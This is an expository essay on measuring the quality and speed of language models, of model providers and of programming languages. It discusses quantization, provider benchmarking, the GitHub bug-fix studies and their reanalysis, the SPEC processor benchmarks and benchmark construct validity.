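The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But a model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again every time. Even if attempts at any one task are independent, some tasks are harder than others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose model A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of its tasks and 30 per cent on the rest. Its average is still 60 per cent, but it needs an average of 1.1 attempts on the easy tasks and 3.3 on the hard ones, so the expected time per success is 133 seconds rather than 100. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost for each problem before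 averaging.

The formula also assumes that the user recognises a failure immediately and without effort. If checking takes time C, the expected time becomes (T + C) ÷ p. With two minutes of checking per attempt, model A needs 300 seconds and model B 210, and the user spends most of that time checking. A program can check some answers almost instantly, for example by running tests on code. But a person who asks for a summary of a long contract may not notice an error until it is too late to try again. The consequences of the error then matter more than the time per attempt.

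### Buying speed with quality

An operator can make a model faster in ways that lower p. The best known is quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the weight data the chip has to fetch at each decode step to a quarter. But it also rounds the weights, and the rounding errors can change which token the model picks.

The loss in quality from lower precision can be too small to matter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, reports that 8-bit precision was nearly lossless in tests, but that 4-bit precision in one part of a smaller version made the calculation fail completely. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen 3.5 in three sizes and found no clear difference in accuracy. At 9 billion weights, the 4-bit version solved 80.0 per cent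 of the tasks and the 16-bit version 81.3 per cent.

Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. If a model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a survey of published results for mid-sized open models, found that many reported changes in accuracy were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. An operator can measure a speed gain in minutes, but may need thousands of questions to measure any loss of accuracy that came with it.

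Some gains in speed don't reduce quality. In speculative decoding, the rule for accepting the small model's guesses can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. The system always accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small one did. Otherwise it accepts the guess only some of the time, and when it rejects one, it draws a replacement in a way that corrects for the difference. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) tried this with a small Gemma 4 model and measured 1.91 to 2.19 times as many tokens per second. With the technique, 172 of 180 replies passed an automatic check, compared with 177 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

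Customers can also pay for speed directly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a fast mode with up to twice the speed at twice the price.

### The same model from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model and sell access to it. Customers may assume that they get the same model everywhere. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests this by running the official weights on its own machines as a reference, giving each provider's service the same questions, and expressing the provider's accuracy as a percentage of the reference. The questions cover the use of software tools, science and the recall of details from long documents. For gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI model that also appears in MLPerf, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 providers, including these:

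| Provider | Minutes per task | Accuracy relative to reference | Cost per task | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | 92% | $0.76 | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | 99% | $0.49 | 2.2% |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | 78% | $0.21 | 0.0% |
| Baseten | 6.6 | 100% | $0.24 | 0.9% |
| Together AI | 16.6 | 81% | $0.35 | 7.3% |
| DeepInfra | 86.0 | 98% | $0.09 | 31.6% |

Faster providers were not consistently less accurate. SambaNova was fast and accurate, while Together AI was slower than most and less accurate. Differences of a few points may be chance, and one provider not shown here scored 104 per cent. But a gap of 20 points is large, and a Google Vertex customer would have seen no failed requests to suggest a problem.

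Google Vertex also took slightly less time per task than Baseten. Dividing each provider's time by its relative accuracy reverses their order, giving about 8.1 minutes for Google Vertex and 6.6 for Baseten. This comparison is rough because accuracy and time were measured on different questions. Artificial Analysis also accounts for accuracy in a chart of providers for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which compares cost and time only for services with at least 90 per cent of the reference accuracy.

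Lower precision is only one cause of such differences. Some providers also limit reply length and cut the model off before it finishes reasoning. With GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest limits got half the reference score or less on the science questions. The lowest-scoring services for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference, which saves the provider money and can make a reply arrive sooner. Most services for a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched their reference.

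Other differences come from mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor scores and traced many to wrong settings for how the program picks tokens. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company then found widespread differences between other providers' services and its own, and released a set of tests to detect them. Moonshot has an interest in this finding because it also sells access to its models, but outsiders have met the same problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 with vLLM's default setup. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 requests to software tools without any formatting errors, but on the engineer's machine these requests were broken from the start.

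Showing that two services differ is easier than showing which is better. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that in 2025 Gao and colleagues compared the replies of 31 commercial Llama services with those of the original models. A statistical test found that 11 of the services produced a different distribution of replies. The test doesn't measure the quality of any reply, so it can't show whether the different replies were worse.

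For this reason, researchers who study providers often measure only speed. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that choosing among providers could raise the average throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90 per cent over the official service, but they caution that this doesn't prove the answers are equally good. The Apertus team timed its model in a single run at five providers and on its own machines, and found that the time to first token varied almost sixfold. *Apertus 1.5* reports that "comparing answer quality across providers proved harder than measuring speed". The team left the quality comparison open, partly for technical reasons. Most of its benchmarks needed the probabilities of given answers, which several providers don't make available, and limits on the number of requests slowed the other tests.

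### The definition of success

A clock measures T, but p depends on what counts as a success. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks by operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, but if they are accurate, Astra scored higher and took less time, so choosing between the two doesn't require a formula.

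The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so dividing by them, which gives about 55 minutes for Astra and 114 for Sol, may not give the true time per success. A model could score 72.6 per cent by completing that share of the tasks and failing the rest entirely, or by doing about three-quarters of every task and finishing none. For a user who needs the whole task done, p would be 0.726 in the first case and zero in the second.

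The same difficulty can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example write code, and one user counts the code as a success if it passes its tests. Model B then takes half as long as model A per success. Suppose a second user also needs code that a colleague can read and change, and that by this standard model A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and model B 30 per cent. Model A now takes 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 seconds per success and model B takes 37.5 ÷ 0.3 = 125, so model A is slightly faster. The two users would rank the models differently even if they agreed on every timing and every line of code.

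## How programming languages have been judged

Long before language models wrote code, programmers disagreed about which code was easy to read and change, and they often credited or blamed the programming language. Researchers have tested such claims by comparing programs that do the same task in different languages, counting bug fixes in the histories of real projects, and giving people programming tasks and scoring the results.

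### The same task in several languages

On the website Rosetta Code, volunteers post solutions to hundreds of programming tasks in whatever languages they like. Nanz and Furia (2014), in *A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code*, analysed 7,087 of these programs, covering 745 tasks and eight languages. They compared the languages in pairs, using only tasks solved in both languages, and usually took the best program in each language, such as the shortest or fastest. To measure speed, they ran each program six times, discarded the first run and averaged the rest.

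For speed they chose 46 tasks that need a lot of calculation, such as sorting up to two million numbers. They also recorded how many programs compiled and how many of those then ran without stopping on an error:

| Language | Typical running time relative to C | Programs that compiled | Programs that then ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 85% | 87% |
| Go | 1.6 | 89% | 98% |
| Java | 3.2 | 78% | 85% |
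| C# | 7.5 | 90% | 93% |
| F# | 8.6 | 95% | 89% |
| Haskell | 24.5 | 84% | 93% |
| Python | 29.8 | 100% | 85% |
| Ruby | 34.1 | 100% | 86% |

C's speed advantage mostly disappeared on 50 everyday tasks, such as checking a credit card number or reversing the words in a sentence. On these tasks, C was not significantly faster than Go or Haskell, and Python was the fastest of the other five languages. The languages also ranked differently by program length. Java programs were typically 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as programs in F#, Haskell, Python or Ruby.

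Even the running times depend on which tasks a comparison includes. On the tasks that F# and Python shared, their running times typically differed by a factor of only 1.1. Their separate comparisons with C suggest that F# is more than three times as fast as Python, because C was faster than F# by a factor of 8.6 and faster than Python by a factor of 29.8. Nanz and Furia also left out any program that ran for more than three minutes, which probably makes the slower languages look faster than they are.

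The failure rates depend on what counts as a failure. Nanz and Furia conclude that Go is the least prone to failure, and they credit its compiler, which finds many errors before a program runs. Python and Ruby check little in advance, so their errors appear later. If programs that didn't compile also count as failures, Ruby and Python come out almost level with Go. Multiplying the last two columns gives success rates of about 87 per cent for Go, 86 for Ruby, 85 for Python and 66 for Java, though these figures are rough because the two columns cover slightly different sets of programs. A reader has to decide whether an error message before the program runs is a failure or a help. Under either definition, a program that finished normally with a wrong answer would count as a success.

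All these timings depend on the implementations used, which were compilers and interpreters from 2014 or earlier. An older experiment shows how much the implementation can matter. One participant found that enlarging a table inside an interpreter for the language Rexx cut a program's running time from 53 seconds to 12, without any change to the program.

That experiment, reported in Prechelt's *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000), also shows how much depends on the programmer. Prechelt collected 80 programs by 74 people, all written to turn phone numbers into words using a dictionary. For each language, Prechelt divided the typical running time of the slower half of the programs by that of the faster half. The ratio ranged from 1.5 for Tcl to 27 for C++. The advantage of C and C++ over the four scripting languages (Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl) in total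 running time was too small to rule out chance. Prechelt concluded that languages tend to differ less than programmers who use the same language.

Nanz and Furia reduced this problem by taking the fastest program for each task in each language. But a language with more contributors is more likely to have a fast program. Their collection had nearly two Python programs per task and only about 1.25 F# programs.

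Prechelt could also compare how long people took to write the programs, which Rosetta Code doesn't record. Programs in scripting languages took less time to write and were a third to a half the length of those in C, C++ and Java. However, the programmers using those three languages were students in a supervised experiment, while the others were volunteers from the internet who reported their own hours. One volunteer had thought about the task for two weeks before starting to count hours. The volunteers were also told in their instructions that the task "should be much easier to do in a scripting language". Prechelt advised readers to trust only large differences.

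### Bug fixes on GitHub

Short programs can't show how many mistakes a team makes over several years. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray, Daryl Posnett, Premkumar Devanbu and Vladimir Filkov studied such mistakes in projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store their code along with a record of every change, called a commit. They took the 50 most popular projects in each of 17 languages and dropped the least active, which left 729 projects with about 1.5 million commits. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix".

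Larger and busier projects naturally have more bug fixes, so the team used a statistical model to allow for this:

log(expected bug fixes) = a + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + language coefficient

The numbers a and b₁ to b₄ are the same for every language. A language coefficient of zero means that projects in that language have about as many bug fixes as average for the data, given their age, size, and number of commits and developers. The coefficient was 0.23 for C++ and −0.23 for Haskell. If the model predicts four bug fixes at a coefficient of zero, it predicts 4 × e^0.23, or about five, for a comparable C++ project and about three for a comparable Haskell project.

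Ray's team reported that 11 of the 17 languages differed from the average number of bug fixes by more than chance would easily explain. C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more, while TypeScript, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala had fewer. The team called the effect small, and language accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation the model measured. But the result pleased many people who already believed that functional languages, which build programs mainly from mathematical functions, lead to fewer mistakes.

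Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, obtained the team's data and tried to repeat the analysis. With the original method they found ten of the 11 associations. They then examined the data and found several errors:

- The earliest "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before the language existed. The software that sorted the files had confused TypeScript code with files of translated text that have the same ending, .ts. Only 16 of 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any.
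- V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, consists mostly of C++, but the data held 2,907 of its JavaScript commits and almost none in C++. The JavaScript files were tests for bugs in the missing C++ code, so the analysis blamed the wrong language.
- The projects included 18 related to Bitcoin, many of them copies that shared part of their history, so some bug fixes counted more than once.

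The search for words such as "fix" had also mislabelled commits. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to judge 400 commits, with three developers looking at each one. By majority vote, 36 per cent of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and 11 per cent of the others were bug fixes that the search had missed. One false match, described as "formatting fixes", replaced tabs with spaces. Another mentioned "infix operators", which contains "fix".

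A further problem came from testing many languages at once. If a language has no real association with bug fixes, a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold will still report one 5 per cent of the time. With 16 independent tests, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. Statisticians can correct for this strictly, by limiting the chance of even one false result, or more mildly, by limiting the share of false results among those reported. The number of languages that remain depends on this choice and on the threshold:

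| Analysis | Languages associated with more or fewer bug fixes |
|---|---|
| Ray's team, 2014 | 11 |
| Ray's team, revised journal version, 2017 | 9 |
| Cleaned data, mild correction, 5% threshold | 7 |
| Cleaned data, strict correction, 1% threshold | 4 (C++, Clojure, Haskell, Scala) |
| The same, also allowing for wrong labels | 4 (C++, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby) |

To allow for wrong labels, Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 100,000 times on random samples of the projects, randomly changing labels at the error rates they had estimated. The coefficient for C++ fell to 0.16, which means about 17 per cent more bug fixes than the average language. They also used the model to predict the number of bug fixes in a single new project. The plausible ranges for C++ and Clojure, the languages at the two extremes, overlapped so much that knowing the language would hardly improve the prediction.

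Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis largely confirmed their work. They had always described the associations as weak, and had warned in the journal version that even these might come from something else, such as the personalities of people who prefer certain languages. They considered the strict correction too strict, and pointed out that seven of the nine associations in the journal version remained with the mild one. They also rechecked 12 of the supposedly false bug fixes and judged 10 to be real.

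Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* with a list of all 71 commits that the developers had rejected out of the 197 labelled as bug fixes. They disagreed with the developers on only six. If Ray and colleagues are right that ten of the 71 were real bug fixes, 61 false labels remain, or 31 per cent of the 197. If ten in every 12 rejected commits were real bug fixes, the rate would be only about 6 per cent, but that seems unlikely because the list includes so many changes to comments, spacing and features.

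The reply also objects to calling the result a confirmation. The original list seemed to favor typed functional languages, but the final four have no obvious pattern. Haskell checks types in advance and Clojure doesn't, yet both had fewer bug fixes. So did Ruby, which isn't usually considered functional. Berger and colleagues doubt that GitHub data can show whether some languages lead to more bugs.

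The two teams disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Both thought the effect was small and might not be real. They disagreed more about how people would read it. Among citations that discussed the 2014 paper's results, Berger and colleagues counted 26 that described the relationship as causal and only four that described it as just an association. The journal version had encouraged the causal reading with sentences such as "functional languages are better than procedural languages".

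### Why bug counts can mislead

Even with perfect labels, a difference in bug fixes might not come from the language. It might come from something else that differs between the groups and also affects the result, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose bug fixes make up 40 per cent of commits in young projects and 20 per cent in old ones, whatever the language. If language A has 80 per cent of its commits in old projects and language B has only 20 per cent, bug fixes will make up 24 per cent of A's commits and 36 per cent of B's, and A will look much safer even though the language made no difference.

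Berger and colleagues found that the share of bug fixes generally falls as a project gets older. Older languages have older projects, so age could distort a comparison between languages. Ray's team included age in their model, along with size and the number of commits, but this correction works only if the model correctly describes how these factors relate to bug fixes. They assumed that bug fixes grow with project size in the same way for every language. This was hard to check with their data, because the Perl projects averaged 194 commits and the C projects 5,451.

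The kind of software matters too. People write operating systems in C and browser games in JavaScript, and an operating system may be harder to get right in any language. Ray's team found no general relationship between the type of software and which languages had more bugs, but Berger and colleagues suspect that the team's categories were too crude to show one. A few careful or careless programmers could also change a language's figures, because a tenth of the developers made half of the commits.

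Finally, many bugs have nothing to do with the language. A programmer who enters the wrong network address will make the same mistake in Haskell as in C. In two projects that Berger and colleagues examined, only about 5 per cent of bugs were related to the language, so a language could prevent a large share of those and barely change the total number of bugs.

### Experiments with people

Researchers can avoid most confounding by assigning people to languages at random. Stefik and Siebert (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, did this with students who had never programmed, to test whether a language's words and symbols make a difference to beginners. They included a placebo, a language called Randomo. They made it by replacing many of the keywords in Quorum, a language that Stefik's team had designed for beginners, with random symbols. The word "if", for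 example, became a colon.

In the first trial, 18 students each used Quorum, Perl or Randomo. In the second, 72 students each used one of six languages, with 11 to 13 students in each group. Nobody taught them the language. They received sample programs with a short description of each, then tried to write six small programs. One task was to store the number 175.3, check whether it was larger than 100, and save a different word depending on the answer. The students could look at the samples only during the first three tasks. Graders divided each program into parts and calculated the percentage that were correct.

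Students who used Quorum, Python or Ruby scored significantly higher than those who used Randomo, but students who used Perl or Java did not. The result became well known, often summarized as Perl being no easier than a random language. That summary is fair but easy to overstate. With about 12 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for Java. Randomo kept most of Quorum's structure, so it was only partly random. The sessions lasted about two hours, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who has used Java for a year.

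Experience changes people's opinions of notation. Stefik and Siebert also asked students to rate how intuitive examples from nine languages were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Non-programmers gave Quorum the highest average, 5.5, and Java 5.0. Programmers gave Java 7.0 and Quorum 6.2. For repeating an instruction ten times, non-programmers preferred Quorum's "repeat 10 times", while programmers preferred the forms they knew from C++ and Java. Quorum's designers ran these studies, which is a reason for caution, although they used the early surveys to design the language rather than to promote a finished one.

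Programmers have argued about static typing longer than about any other feature. A type is a kind of data, such as a number or a piece of text. With static typing, the compiler checks before the program runs that each operation receives the right type, so it rejects an attempt to divide a name by two. With dynamic typing, the error appears only when the program reaches that line. Supporters of static typing say it catches mistakes early and helps people understand unfamiliar code. Opponents say it slows them down and rejects some programs that would have worked.

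Nanz and Furia report that an early trial by Stefan Hanenberg, with 49 students and 27 hours of development time, found no significant overall difference between static and dynamic typing. Later experiments tested narrower questions. In 2012 Clemens Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues had 27 people use unfamiliar code without documentation, once with static types and once without. Static types made some tasks faster and others slower. Stefik and Hanenberg write in *The Programming Language Wars* (2014) that nearly all repetitions of such studies have found that static typing increases productivity on average. The repetitions varied the conditions, for example by giving people documentation or an editor that helps them write code. Hanenberg ran many of these trials, so confirmation by other groups would strengthen the case.

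Researchers have found larger effects for programs that do several things at once. If two parts of a program change the same data at the same time, they can corrupt it. Programmers traditionally prevent this with locks, which make one part wait for the other. With a newer method, transactional memory, the system detects a clash, undoes one of the changes and tries again. In a study of 237 undergraduates, those who used locks made roughly seven or eight times as many errors as those who used transactional memory.

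A feature can help with one part of a job and hinder another. AccessComputing, a University of Washington project, describes an experiment in which teams of students built a search engine for desktop computers. Teams with transactional memory were among the first to have a working program and spent less than half as much time on one common type of crash, but they had more trouble making the program fast. The methods might therefore rank differently if judged by the first working version rather than the finished product.

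### AI agents as programmers

Berger and colleagues mention an experiment that would avoid many of these problems. Several teams of experienced programmers would write the same large application in different languages. Researchers rarely do this because it would cost too much. Recently, though, AI agents, which are models that can write and run code on their own, have made something similar affordable.

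Endoh (2026), in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had Anthropic's coding agent write a very simplified version of Git, a program that records changes to files, in 13 languages. The agent did 600 runs, according to InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026). It finished soonest and at the lowest cost in Ruby, Python and JavaScript, which are dynamically typed. Statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. These figures are for writing the program, and a program that takes longer to write may still run faster.

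Endoh is one of Ruby's developers, and Ruby did well, but the code and results are public, so others can check them. The test also included Python and Ruby with a separate type checker, and the agent then took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long in Python and 2.0 to 3.2 times as long in Ruby. This comparison isolates the effect of type checking better than comparing Python with Java does, because most of the language stays the same. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the human trials that favoured static typing, because checking types takes work at the start, and that work has little time to become useful in a small program that nobody has to maintain.

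Using one agent for every language removes differences between programmers, but the agent isn't equally good at every language. It was probably trained on far more Python than Scheme. Bruce Hauman, a programmer who commented on Endoh's post, pointed out that languages like Scheme and Clojure use many nested brackets, and that an agent without a tool to repair them would be at a disadvantage. Programmers who use less common languages have often built such tools.

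Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and controlled for the problems' difficulty. The number of tokens the models used varied greatly and consistently by language. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile. They also revised solutions that already passed the tests, and sometimes treated the tests as unreliable. Some of the extra tokens therefore come from the agents' habits, which may change with the next model. These results can help someone choose a language for an agent now, but they don't show which language is easier for people to read or learn.

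### Arguments over a science of languages

Some researchers consider a science of language design unrealistic, and the obstacles in the studies above give them good reason. Programmers differ widely, people use languages for very different jobs, and an experiment short enough to control is too short to resemble real work. Results from beginners may not apply to experts, and a trial with experts will partly measure which languages they already know.

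Stefik and Hanenberg reject the extreme form of this view, which they call "Unique Snowflakes". They argue that if programmers were so different that each needed a separate language, experiments would find no consistent differences between features. The trials on locks, typing and notation did find such differences. They also reject the opposite extreme, "One Language to Rule Them All", because a child making an animation and an engineer at NASA have different needs. They want researchers to build a catalogue of features, similar to the diagnostic manual psychiatrists use, with repeatable tests of how each feature affects people.

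Their argument shows that researchers can learn something about languages by experiment, but not how to get from a list of features to a verdict on a whole language. Features can affect each other. For instance, the benefit of static typing may depend on how good the compiler's error messages are. Even if the effects simply added up, somebody would still have to decide how many minutes of a beginner's time are worth one bug in a finished product.

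The catalogue would also be short at present. Stefik, Hanenberg and their collaborators reviewed 359 papers from three series of workshops about how people use programming languages. Stefik and Hanenberg report that good methods of gathering evidence were uncommon, even though one would expect researchers at such workshops to study users carefully. They suspected that more prestigious conferences did even worse. Antti-Juhani Kaijanaho, a computer scientist, searched the wider literature up to 2012. Of 2,056 publications that looked relevant, only 180 reported evidence on whether a particular design decision worked. A few topics, including static typing and the notation for loops, had at least five studies each.

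Stefik and Hanenberg think universities partly cause this shortage by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, since a careful experiment can take years to produce one paper. They admit that they have no direct evidence for this. They add that designers do care about the people who will use their languages.

### How programmers choose

Most programmers have to choose a language without good evidence about its quality, and quality is only part of the decision. Leo Meyerovich and Ariel Rabkin surveyed programmers about their reasons for choosing a language. According to Nanz and Furia's summary, a language's features, such as its reliability, mattered less than existing code, open-source libraries and previous experience. Speed was an exception, ranking second among all the reasons.

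These choices can be sensible. A company with a million lines of working PHP would have to rewrite them to switch languages, and a programmer who has spent years learning C++ would have to start again. Stefik and Hanenberg call such people dependents, because their work relies on a language's continued success whether or not they like its design. A library that does most of a job can also save far more time than better loop syntax.

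Popularity is poor evidence of quality. A language can attract users because it has many libraries, and its users then write more libraries. Stefik and Hanenberg asked 39 colleges in the American Midwest which language they used in their first programming course, and the answers included about nine languages, from Python and Java to COBOL. The colleges taught similar students, and published research gave them no sound basis for choosing among these languages.

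Research can help with narrower decisions. A teacher has some evidence that the notation of Python or Ruby helps complete beginners in their first two hours. A student writing a program that does several things at once has evidence that transactional memory prevents errors. Someone sorting millions of numbers has good reason to expect C to be faster than Python. None of these results establishes which language is best. Nanz and Furia measured length, speed, memory use and failures for the same eight languages, but did not combine the measures into an overall ranking because different projects would weight them differently.

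## What "good" means for a tool with many uses

Ranking general-purpose language models poses the same difficulty that Nanz and Furia had with programming languages. As Church and Alonso describe it, the evaluator has to predict how well a machine will run an unknown program, with unknown inputs, for unknown users with unknown budgets and utility functions. In economics, a utility function gives each outcome a number based on how much a person values it.

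The maker of a narrower tool can find most of this out. A company that runs a search engine can sample past searches and check how good the results were. Engineers also estimate the typical workloads of databases and networks. Church and Alonso ask how anyone could take such a sample for a general-purpose machine. A company with a popular chat service has records of what its users ask, but those records leave out everyone who uses a different service, as well as the jobs that nobody brings to a model because current models can't do them.

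### How SPEC compared processors

Church and Alonso use computer processors as their example, since these are also general-purpose. In the 1980s, buyers wanted to know which computer was fastest. The usual tests were short artificial programs such as Dhrystone, which manufacturers could tune their machines to run well. John Mashey, who worked on computer performance at the time, recalls that engineers were sick of being bothered with "dumb benchmarks".

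In Mashey's account, a Silicon Valley bar owner who followed the industry told engineers to give him something better if they didn't like the existing tests. Engineers from rival companies met in his bar and found that they were already testing their machines with some of the same real programs, including the compiler GCC and the circuit simulator Spice. But each company used different inputs, so nobody could compare the results.

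They agreed to use the same inputs, and in November 1988 they incorporated what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC. Wikipedia's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation* traces it to four manufacturers: Apollo Computer, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems and Sun Microsystems. When a journalist asked whether letting computer companies run the tests was like letting foxes guard the henhouse, Mashey replied that nobody is better than a fox at keeping other foxes away from the hens.

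According to SPEC's own timeline, the first set of tests came out in 1989 and had ten programs that needed a lot of calculation. SPEC timed each program on a reference machine, the VAX 11/780, and rated other machines by comparison:

rating = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

If the VAX takes 1,000 seconds to run a program and a newer machine takes 200, the newer machine's rating is 5. SPEC then combined the ratings for all the programs, using a method explained in a later section. It originally proposed publishing two numbers per machine, but buyers found that too complicated and wanted one. Church and Alonso report that the ratings have risen by a factor of 50,000 in 40 years. Calculating that figure requires linking results from several generations of tests, because SPEC kept changing the programs and switched to a newer reference machine in 1995.

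SPEC could compare machines by time alone because every machine runs the same programs on the same inputs and must produce the same correct output. If a machine compiles a file incorrectly, its time doesn't count. Nobody has to decide which of two machines compiled a file better when both did it correctly. MLPerf's speed tests of language models set minimum accuracy scores for the same reason.

Church and Alonso call SPEC an "existence proof" that people can make useful general statements about a general-purpose tool without knowing who will use it or for what. They hope for similar statements about the quality of language models. But SPEC is proof only for statements about speed, with the output held constant. When two models summarise the same contract, both summaries may be acceptable but one may be more useful, and an evaluator of quality has to measure that difference. Church and Alonso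 acknowledge part of this difficulty when they write that performance meant execution time for SPEC but means accuracy and other measures for models.

Even SPEC had some trouble because it couldn't know how each processor would be used. The best processor for scientific calculation may not be the best for jobs that depend mostly on memory. SPEC's main set of test programs grew from 10 to 43 by 2017, divided into four categories, and SPEC also created separate tests for web servers, mail servers, graphics and Java programs. Someone buying a mail server could then look for a mail result and ignore the general rating.

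### Quality for one user

A simple formula shows how the quality of a model can depend on its user. Divide the user's work into kinds of task, numbered 1 to n. Let wᵢ be the share of the workload that task i takes, so that the shares add up to 1, and let uᵢ be the value to this user of the model's results on that task. The model's quality for the user is then

Q = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ = Σ wᵢuᵢ

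The next section covers how evaluators obtain u. For now, suppose that everyone accepts the following scores for two models, and that users do only coding and writing:

| | Coding | Writing | Q for a user with 80% coding | Q for a user with 20% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 63 | 72 |

For the first user, model A's quality is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. This user should choose A and the second user should choose B, although they agree on all four scores. To find where the models tie, let c be the share of coding:

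90c + 50(1 − c) = 60c + 75(1 − c)

This simplifies to 55c = 25, so the models tie when coding is about 45 per cent of the work. A is the better choice above that share, and B below it.

A model ranks first for every possible user only if it is at least as good as its rivals at every task. A model C with 92 in coding and 76 in writing would beat both A and B whatever the workload. If its writing score were 74, a user who only writes would still be better off with B. Church and Alonso use the term "split decision" for a result in which one system does better on some tasks and another does better on others. Their example is SuperGLUE, an older set of eight language tasks, where people did better than machines on four and worse on the other four. They recommend finding out why the tasks split this way, since knowing the reason may help users see which group they belong to.

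The shares in the formula are hard to determine because they depend on whether we count tasks or time. Suppose someone writes 80 emails a month, at three minutes each, and 20 small programs, at an hour each. Coding is 20 per cent of this person's tasks but 83 per cent of the time, 20 hours out of 24. Model B wins by 14 points if we count tasks, but model A wins by about 21 if we count time.

An average workload can also mislead. If half of a service's users do 80 per cent coding and the other half do 20 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, though no user has that workload. At that share A beats B by 70 to 67.5, so a company that had to offer everyone the same model would choose A. Half of its users would then get a result 14 points worse than they would have got from B.

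Budgets matter because the same advantage is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose Model A, which leads by 19 points for the user whose work is 80 per cent coding, costs a dollar more per task than B. The lead is worth 38 cents to a student who values a point at 2 cents, so the student should choose B, but it is worth $9.50 to a company that values a point at 50 cents, so the company should choose A.

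People can use more than one model. Someone who uses A for code and B for writing gets a quality of 87 if coding is 80 per cent of their work and 78 if it is 20 per cent, which is better in both cases than either model alone. But they have to pay for two services and know which one to use for each job.

The formula also lets good results on one task make up for bad results on another, but often they don't. A shop that uses a model to answer its customers may reject any model that promises refunds the shop doesn't give, however well the model writes. A weighted sum is the wrong calculation for such a user, and a minimum score for each task would be closer to the right one.

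### Construct validity

The values of u usually come from benchmarks. A score of 90 in coding helps a user only if the benchmark measures the kind of coding the user wants done. A score on short competition puzzles may be a poor predictor of how well a model can repair a ten-year-old payroll system.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they wanted to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and lists several kinds of evidence for it. The test should cover all the important parts of the ability, its tasks should resemble real situations, and its scores should predict later performance. The scores should also agree with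 those from other tests of the same ability, and should not simply follow those from tests of something else. A supposed reasoning test whose scores rose and fell with a model's vocabulary would fail this last check.

To assess published benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which narrowed the set to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove papers that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 of these that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered questions about each benchmark, including what it was meant to measure and whether its creators had defined that ability.

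For 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks, the creators gave a definition. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the ability had many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is an example. Multiplying the figures gives a rough division of all 445:

| Definition of the ability tested | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Widely agreed | 41% |
| Contested | 37% |
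| None | 22% |

A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault in a benchmark. People disagree about what harmlessness is, and a creator who picks one definition and states it has done what Wallach and colleagues recommend. Readers can then decide whether to accept that definition. With the 22 per cent that have no definition, readers have to guess what the score measures.

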